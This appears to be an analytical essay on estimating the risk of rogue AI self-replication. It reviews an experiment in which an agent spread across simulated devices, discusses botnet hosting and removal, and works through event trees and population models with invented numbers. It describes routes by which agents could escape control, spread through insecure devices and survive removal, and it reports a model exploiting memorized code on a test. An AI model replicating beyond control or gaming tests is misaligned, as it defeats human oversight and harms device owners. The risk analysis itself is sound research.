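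The TV boxes cost about $55 each, and none could hold a 26-billion-parameter model alone, so the researchers split the model across fifteen of them. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that each box held two of the model's layers and passed its output to the next. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word, so a 100-word paragraph would take nearly six minutes. This shows that about $825 of hardware can run a fairly capable model. People set up the boxes, so the experiment is not evidence that an agent could take over fifteen of them and arrange them this way.

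For the spreading experiment, the researchers built a closed network of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. They placed an agent on one device and left the others accessible to anyone on the network without a password. The agent ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters that takes up more than a terabyte. The model was too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and sent its instructions from there. The agent installed Llama 3.1 8B, a different and far smaller model, on each device it reached.

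GLM-5.2 was very reliable at this task. It reached 34 of the 35 new devices across the five trials, if the starting device counts as one of the eight. But five trials are very few, and four complete successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

No model has been shown to have a 71% chance (8/9 × 4/5) of setting itself up on a new device and then spreading to all the others, because one of those rates came from Qwen and the other from GLM-5.2, on different machines. AISI's best scores for separate domains raised the same problem. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, correctly complains that the alarming version of the story came from combining separate experiments.

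### Why the small models didn't finish

None of the small models (up to 30 billion parameters) that Zhou and Freeman tested could spread through the network on its own, although they managed many of the individual steps. Tom's Hardware reports that the smaller models could ask a larger model for help but didn't make good use of it.

The result of 8 out of 9 makes the 9-billion-parameter model look more reliable than it was, because a model that fails half the time can still get most types of hardware working if it has several tries at each. Centrum.cz gives the model's set-up success rate as 45%. At that rate, the model would set up seven new devices in a row, with one try at each, about once in 270 attempts (0.45⁷), even if it never failed at anything else. At GLM-5.2's rate of 34 in 35, the chance is 82%.

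A real replicator could try again after a failure, though a failed attempt on slow hardware might waste days. It could also learn from earlier copies. When copies of the 9-billion-parameter model left notes for their successors, the set-up rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. At 84%, the chance of seven successes in a row is 30%, about eighty times the chance at 45%. A forecaster who multiplied the first copy's success rate by itself for every later copy would miss this improvement.

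Whether small models fail also depends on the test, since a 27-billion-parameter model completed Palisade's chain in a third of its attempts. Zhou and Freeman's result therefore applies only to the models and devices they tested.

### The end-of-2026 projection

A model that spreads through household devices has to be capable enough to complete the chain and small enough to run on those devices. GLM-5.2 is capable enough, at least for the simplified test, but it is about 25 times the size of the largest models that Zhou and Freeman class as small. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, they say no model yet meets both requirements. They expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate.

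They got that date using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score for general ability. They took GLM-5.2's score as the requirement and extrapolated the past improvement of small models to estimate when one would reach it. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that they call the result a rough estimate.

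General ability is a reasonable proxy, since models that do better on most tests tend to be better agents too. But the index doesn't measure replication. A small model could match GLM-5.2's score by improving at mathematics or general knowledge and still lose track of a long task. The projection could also be too late. GLM-5.2 is the weakest model known to have passed the test, but a somewhat weaker one might also pass, and small models would reach that level sooner.

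Tests of GLM-5.2's successor give another reason to be careful with general scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on tests by Irregular, which had helped run Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests. In one set, GLM-5.3 had to find weaknesses researchers had planted in publicly available code. Its memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorized code this way. If small models' scores are rising partly because they have memorized more, the index will overstate how well they would cope with an unfamiliar device.

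Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. It completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for a model with public weights. That fits the assumption that such models are still improving. But the projection concerns models with at most 30 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3's results don't settle whether those are catching up as quickly as projected. Researchers could check this directly by giving the best small models the same eight-device test at the end of the year.

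Even if a small model matched GLM-5.2's score on time, that would not show that small replicators are possible. Zhou and Freeman write only that they "may be possible soon after" small models reach GLM-5.2's level. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a small model matches the score on time, a 60% chance that such a model could then complete the simplified chain, and a 30% chance that a model able to do that could also spread on real devices. These made-up numbers multiply to about 13%. Using the 70% as the chance of a real replicator would leave out the last two steps.

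Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have chosen summer 2027 as the time to be really worried. He therefore disagrees with Zhou and Freeman about timing, by a matter of months. He also said that Anthropic might well be making better predictions, because its staff know about research that he can't see.

### Two million TV boxes

Sceptical security experts argued that AI models are too big to move around efficiently and couldn't find enough computing power to run independently. These objections would still matter once small models became capable enough, so they are a more serious challenge to the forecast than the complaint that the experiments were artificial.

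Zhou and Freeman respond to the size problem by saying that an infected device could download the weights from a public site, and that some infected devices wouldn't need to hold a model at all. Tom's Hardware replies that downloads of several gigabytes, and constant traffic between devices sharing one model, would be very easy to detect. A replicator that relied on a public site would also be less independent than one that carried its own weights, because whoever runs the site could notice the downloads and block them.

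Anthropic's estimates of computing power support the sceptics' case. Zhou and Freeman considered a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices, most of them TV boxes. With fifteen boxes to a copy, it could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, which together would have roughly the computing power of 40 Nvidia H100 chips. In the 2024 debate about escaped agents, one participant mentioned renting 24 of these chips without an identity check. The whole botnet would therefore supply less than twice the computing power that one person had rented in a week. The true figure is probably lower than 40 chips, because the researchers measured the boxes' speed on a local network, and boxes in different homes would take longer to pass work to one another.

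A botnet of this kind would be valuable to a rogue agent mainly because it is hard to shut down. A hosting company can close a customer's account, but no one can switch off two million devices in people's homes at once. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, found the study worrying for this reason, and because an AI worm might improvise new ways to hijack devices as it spread.

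It would also spread slowly. At the speeds measured on the TV boxes, the 9-billion-parameter model would take 28 to 51 hours to prepare a new host and the larger one 71 to 150 hours, while an ordinary worm needs seconds. Tom's Hardware calculates that a single agent would take about 6,300 years to infect two million devices, even at 28 hours each. If 100,000 agents worked at the same time, they could do it in about 23 days. Whether they could reach that number depends on how fast they multiply and how fast defenders remove them.

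Michael Bailey, the botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, expects a real AI botnet to work differently. It might install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, instead of copying a whole model onto every device. Ordinary code could do the routine work, with a model used only when something unexpected happened. This would avoid much of the size and speed problem. But Bailey thinks "self-replicating" is a misnomer for such a botnet. A forecaster who required every infected device to run a model would leave this route out.

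Bailey also questions how much AI would add. Mirai, a botnet that knocked large parts of the web offline in 2016, already ran on routers and cameras with different chips, although people had to adapt its code for each new kind. A model could take over that work, but Bailey doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way". He expects AI to make botnets cheaper to build but not to give them new abilities.

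### What the critics got right

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, complained that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered them to succeed. He is right about self-replication and hacking, because GLM-5.2 installed another model, not itself, and didn't have to break into anything. His complaint about agency is weaker, because although researchers told the agent to spread, it then carried out a long sequence of actions across the network.

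Zhou and Freeman had already disclosed the most important of these limits. They wrote that the open access made their result an upper bound on real-world success, and that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. They also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", a line quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, answered "Not yet" to the question of whether the study was evidence of AI worms spreading through the real world, and Anthropic agrees with him on that.

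The open access is also less artificial than it sounds, since some of the cheap boxes used by Kimwolf left the factory with similar access open, according to Centrum.cz. But Kimwolf's creators took over more than two million devices without running a model on each one. An AI worm would have its biggest advantage on devices that take some ingenuity to break into, and the spreading experiment didn't include any. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested did break into varied machines, which is evidence for that step, but not for small models running on TV boxes.

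Martin's charge of exaggeration applies more to how Anthropic presented the study than to the experiments. The title, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, can easily give the impression that they may already be capable of it, but the opening sentence says that small models may be months away. The title also doesn't mention that the only model with public weights that completed the test was far too large for the devices in the warning.

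News reports made the claims stronger. Zhou and Freeman wrote that small models could complete "many of the individual steps". The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says they could complete "the many steps needed for replication", although it later says that the models struggled with the whole sequence. It also reports that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving. The original projection was that they would match GLM-5.2, which had spread only through a simplified network.

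The headline of Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) combines Amodei's September warning with the October study. But Zhou and Freeman had called a replicator "challenging to shut down", and they noted that when an internet provider quarantined customers whose devices had Mirai, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. They also recommended secure default passwords, which Britain already requires. Bailey likewise thinks the right response is mostly ordinary security, such as installing updates and isolating vulnerable devices.

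Engadget suggests the warning may have been marketing, since Anthropic filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thinks AI companies are more likely to be worried about reckless competitors. Shwartz-Ziv works for one of Anthropic's competitors, so a reader who discounts Anthropic's warning because of its commercial interests has similar reason to be a little wary of his criticism, though neither company's interests affect how many devices GLM-5.2 reached.

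Some experts took a milder view. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, treated the study as a reminder to watch for the point at which models become capable enough. Zhou and Freeman were unsure what form replication would take. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models may target smart devices*, they imagine a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices, a powerful hacking model that breaks into data centres, or a model that cheats people out of computing credits. Objections to TV boxes don't affect the last two possibilities, but the three experiments provide little evidence for them.

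Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the study made more sense as a hypothetical than as a prediction. After that summer's incidents, she considered it reasonable to ask whether AI models might spread by themselves, but nobody yet knew how likely that was. "It's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed," she said. The study gives forecasters no good way to narrow that range much. It justifies somewhat higher estimates of the chance that small models will soon be able to spread, but the chance that they would find enough computing power and survive on real devices remains a guess.

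## One replication estimate calculated four ways

Even with the evidence from 2026, forecasters have to guess the probabilities of most of the steps between a capable agent and a catastrophe. How they combine those guesses can affect the final estimate as much as the guesses themselves. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that rogue replication will kill at least a million people within ten years. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

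The forecaster gives a 90% chance that somebody builds a capable agent. Such an agent could get outside human control by escaping on its own (20%), through theft or a leak (15%), or because people release it (40%). The forecaster then gives a 40% chance that the agent acquires resources, a 30% chance that it survives attempts to remove it, and a 5% chance that it causes a catastrophe, judging each without thinking about the others.

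### From 0.11% to 9.8%

The simplest calculation considers only agents that escape on their own, and treats the steps as independent:

0.90 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.11%

This leaves out two of the three routes. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60), or 59.2%, so the second calculation is

0.90 × 0.592 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.32%

Including the missing routes roughly triples the estimate. The 59.2% assumes that the routes are independent, but this matters little here. However the routes are related, the chance that at least one works is between 40% and 75%, which would put the total between 0.22% and 0.41%. The calculation also assumes that agents do equally well after getting out by any route, which is doubtful because people can release agents too weak to escape by themselves.

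The third calculation adds a shared cause, as in the earlier example of the permissive and resistant worlds. The forecaster now thinks there is a 70% chance that the world's defences are strong and a 30% chance that they are weak. Each step's average probability stays the same.

| Step | Average | Strong defences | Weak defences | Given all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
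| Getting outside control | 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Acquiring resources | 40% | 25% | 75% | 40% |
| Surviving removal | 30% | 12% | 72% | 46% |
| Causing catastrophe | 5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 14% |

With strong defences, the last three steps multiply to 0.25 × 0.12 × 0.005, or 0.015%. With weak defences, they multiply to 0.75 × 0.72 × 0.155, or 8.37%. The total is therefore

0.90 × 0.592 × (0.70 × 0.015% + 0.30 × 8.37%) = 1.3%

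This corrects the error of treating the steps as independent and gives an estimate about four times higher. More than 99% of the risk comes from the scenario in which defences are weak.

A single chain gives the same answer if the forecaster uses the conditional probabilities in the last column. But the forecaster would have to raise the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 14%, and Yudkowsky doubts that people make such adjustments in full.

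Weak security would probably also help agents escape control. If the chance of escape were 50% with strong security and 81% with weak security, the average would still be 59%, but the total would rise to 1.8%.

The fourth calculation keeps the shared cause but stops at survival and calls that a catastrophe:

0.90 × 0.592 × (0.70 × 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.72) = 9.8%

Dropping the last step gives 9.8%, which on the forecaster's assumptions is the probability that a population of rogue agents will survive attempts to remove it. As an estimate of the probability of a million deaths, 9.8% is about seven times too high. It is easy to confuse the two probabilities when there is so little evidence about the last step.

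Errors in opposite directions can also offset each other, which makes them harder to notice. A forecaster who considered only self-escape, assumed independence and stopped at survival would get 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.30, or 2.2%. This result is much closer to 1.3% than the first calculation's, even though the forecaster made one more mistake.

### A hundred attempts

The 20% for self-escape has to cover every attempt by every capable agent over ten years. Tests usually measure the success rate of a single attempt, which may be far lower. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

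1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

But the 2% could instead be the chance that the developer's security has a flaw that any agent would find immediately. In that case, the first attempt succeeds if the flaw exists and all 100 attempts fail if it doesn't, so the chance of at least one success is still 2%.

The truth could easily lie between these extremes. If there is a 10% chance that a flaw exists, and each attempt has a 20% chance of finding it if it does, a single attempt again succeeds 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 10%, and making ten thousand attempts would not increase it.

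*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses independence as a baseline for calculating how often agents will start behaving unsafely over many opportunities. It warns that failures can cluster when agents share prompts or run on the same model version. A hundred copies of one model with identical instructions may therefore amount to only a few independent attempts.

Attempts also affect one another. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who then stop the agent for good. In each round the agent succeeds 2% of the time, gets caught 9.8% of the time, and otherwise tries again. Even with unlimited attempts, its chance of ever succeeding is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.098), or about 17%. Notes from failed attempts could raise that chance by helping later agents avoid the same mistakes.

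### More than one successor

A single working copy doesn't make a lasting population. Rogue replication persists when each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, express this condition with three quantities: q is the chance that an agent's attempt to add to the population succeeds, κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ (mu) is the share of the population lost in the time an attempt takes. In that time, N agents gain κqN new members and lose μN, so the population grows only if

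κq > μ

Suppose each success adds one agent and defenders remove 20% of the agents in each interval. An agent lasts five intervals on average, so it needs a success rate above 20% to more than replace itself. At a success rate of 25%, an agent leaves an average of 1.25 successors. Starting from 1,000 agents, the population grows to about 12,600 after 52 intervals at that rate, but shrinks to about 70 at a rate of 15%.

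The success rate of one attempt is a poor guide to whether agents will spread. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 81% success rate in Palisade's experiment. Agents with that rate would die out if defenders removed them after one attempt on average, because each would leave only 0.81 successors. Agents with a 19% success rate would spread if each made ten attempts, leaving 1.9 successors on average.

Luck also matters while the population is small. Suppose each agent leaves 1.25 successors on average, and new copies and removals occur at random but at steady rates. A population that starts with one agent has an 80% chance of dying out (1 ÷ 1.25). If it starts with ten, the chance is 11% (0.8¹⁰).

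A chain for one attempt estimates the chance that a particular agent makes a working copy. A chain for the whole world estimates the chance that at least one population becomes established anywhere, which also depends on how many agents try, how often they try and how quickly defenders remove them. Putting a laboratory success rate straight into the worldwide chain can make the estimate much too low or much too high.

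Crawley and Tanaka's main interest is in agents that work together. If larger groups succeed more often, a population may shrink when it is small and grow when it is large, even though no individual agent has become more capable. They write the success rate of a group of N agents as

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that someone has tested, and β (beta) describes how much extra members help. In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a 10% success rate when growth requires 20%. Their β of 0.035 means that each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. The population would start to grow at about 463 agents, which a test with 16 would not reveal.

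Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that any real population is near such a threshold. The threshold of 463 agents depends heavily on β. Doubling β to 0.07 would lower the threshold to 86, while reducing it to 0.02 would raise the threshold to nearly 5,800. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents, so nobody outside the company has much basis for choosing a value of β. The theory also assumes that computing power doesn't run out and that defenders remove the same share of a large population as of a small one. Ngo argued in 2024 that large operations would be easier to find. If so, the success rate needed for growth would rise with the population, and there might be no threshold.

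### Trees, networks and ranges

An event tree, the method Rasmussen's team used for reactors, uses branches to represent shared causes, alternative routes and repeated attempts, which a single row of percentages can't represent. The calculation with strong and weak defences is a small event tree. It branches first on the state of the defences, and the probability of each later step depends on the branch.

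Researchers have begun to apply such trees to AI. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a "bow-tie" diagram with the loss of human control at its centre. Six threats, including power-seeking AI systems and people who misuse AI, lead to the loss of control, and six consequences, including economic breakdown, follow from it.

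*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) is closer to a single chain. Its simulation, based on the attack on Hugging Face, counts an incident only if an agent cheats on its task, escapes containment, gains usable access, persists and avoids detection. Anthropic's agents broke into real companies without having to escape containment, so a model of that summer's incidents would need at least one more branch.

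Trees quickly become unwieldy, because ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 paths. A Bayesian network stores the same information more compactly, in a diagram with a point for each uncertain event and arrows from causes to effects. Each point has a table giving the event's probability for every combination of outcomes of its direct causes. In the worked example, arrows would run from the state of the defences to resources, survival and catastrophe.

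A forecaster can also use a network to reason backwards from evidence. If we learn that rogue agents have acquired resources and survived a serious attempt to remove them, the probability that defences are weak rises from 30% to 89%, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 5% to 14%. The network calculates these changes, so the forecaster doesn't have to revise each later number by intuition.

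*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to decide when an AI system is too dangerous, and notes that researchers have hardly explored them for AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain some of the difficulties. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. The number of possible connections also grows fast, from 10 pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten.

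Most current models of AI risk treat their quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider "rarely justified". For instance, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But including each connection adds another number to guess, and a bad guess may distort the result more than leaving the connection out. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to use fewer quantities.

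Forecasters can also give a range for each step instead of a single percentage. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of answers. Ranges alone don't account for shared causes, though. If the simulation draws each step's value separately, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, which in the worked example is 0.32% again. To get 1.3%, the simulation has to draw the state of the defences first and then use the matching values for all three steps.

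In the example, there is a 70% chance that the risk is 0.008% and a 30% chance that it is 4.5%. The risk is therefore more likely than not to be below 0.01%, but the probability of catastrophe is the average, 1.3%.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, but he thought averages were misleading when the inputs are so uncertain. He preferred to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That is useful for someone deciding what to investigate, because learning which world we live in would change the estimate a lot. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average, because the less likely, more dangerous worlds can account for nearly all the risk.

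### Asking for the answer directly

A forecaster can check all these methods against a direct estimate of the outcome by asking other people for the overall probability before showing them the steps. If they say 5% and the chain gives 0.3%, at least one of the estimates is wrong, and comparing the reasons behind them may reveal a route the chain omits or a cause that several steps share.

Direct estimates need checking too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, if present trends continued. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The areas probably overlap and share causes, so the experts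 may think the overall chance is lower, but their separate ratings don't establish what overall chance they would give.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey that asked forecasters directly about various kinds of harm but, for many questions, also asked them to assume a particular pace of AI progress. This compromise accounts for one important shared cause without dividing the outcome into steps.

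### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

One of the most detailed attempts to combine these remedies concerns human criminals and spies, not rogue AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian networks to model nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes, so the probability for one attempt stays separate from the number of attempts.

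An attempt consists of up to 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers asked for the probability of each step, assuming the previous one had succeeded. If several methods could achieve a step, they distinguished between attackers who can try them all and attackers who have to choose one. The formula for alternative routes applies only to attackers who can try them all.

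Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the numbers for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, then discussed their estimates and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. Each simulation run drew all its numbers from a single expert, which preserves the connections between that expert's answers. Multiplying each reviewer's ratings of Carlsmith's premises before averaging the results follows the same principle.

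In the models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI seemed to reduce losses. Murray and colleagues suspect that the apparent reduction was partly an artefact, because Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI. This removed some of the very large losses, which lowered the average.

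People can agree on the steps and still reach very different estimates of total risk. In the small-company scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the experts expected AI to increase total risk far more, in some cases by more than ten times as much, because they gave much higher figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack.

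The models leave out defenders' responses to AI, treat every step as a complete success or a complete failure, and can't cover entirely new kinds of attack. A team member adds in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about the work, that the models treat all their parameters as independent, so that, for example, the number of attacks doesn't rise when attacks become more profitable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

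### Are the numbers only guesses?

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that adding detail to a model was worthwhile when the data were so poor, because it could provide "a false sense of accuracy". The worked example's total of 1.3% is open to the same objection, because it assumes a 15.5% chance of catastrophe with weak defences, and hardly any evidence favours that figure over 3% or 50%. A 3% chance would give a total of 0.26%, and a 50% chance would give 4.3%.

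Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines that we have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, we might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But we know that only one of the six sides has a star, which he calls a Belief of 1/6. We also know that two sides are blank, so at most four could have a star, which he calls a Plausibility of 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures our ignorance about the three sides we haven't seen.

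Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is both for and against a catastrophe. A probability of 25% could come from someone with plenty of evidence, or from someone with almost none, most of it three to one against. For the last step of rogue replication, an honest forecaster would probably report a very low Belief and a very high Plausibility, which would be more informative than 5% alone. But a government choosing how much to spend on defences still has to decide how heavily to weigh the possibility, and a wide gap between the two numbers does little to help it decide.

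A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that if experts agree about each narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, so using the organisers' model hides the largest uncertainty. He expected better results from asking experts to estimate the total directly and explain their estimates, because they could consider things the model leaves out, such as attackers putting in more effort when attacks pay well.

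The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may imagine different scenarios. They cited a textbook that points to studies from the 1980s and 1990s in favour of breaking questions up, but admitted that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained. They hoped to collect both direct and detailed estimates and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed ones, but hadn't yet had the time or money.

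Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, though they don't claim that their own numbers are precise. The 1975 reactor study supports this argument. Lewis and colleagues could object to its averaging of two control-rod estimates that were a million times apart only because Rasmussen's team had written the calculation down instead of just calling the risk "very low".

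A rough model can also be good enough for comparing defences. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models and checking whether they rank the options in the same order, even if their totals differ. In the worked example, completely preventing agents from escaping on their own would reduce the risk from 1.3% to 1.1%, because people could still steal or deliberately release them. Halving the chance that the world's defences are weak would instead reduce it to 0.7%. The second option reduces the risk more whether the chance of catastrophe with weak defences is 3% or 50%, although the total risk changes about sixteenfold.

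That ranking could still be wrong if the model leaves out an important route or if one option costs far more than the other. Jackson and colleagues also warn that models covering only some possible scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Such a model can help a government choose between two defences, but it can't show that the risk is low enough to ignore.
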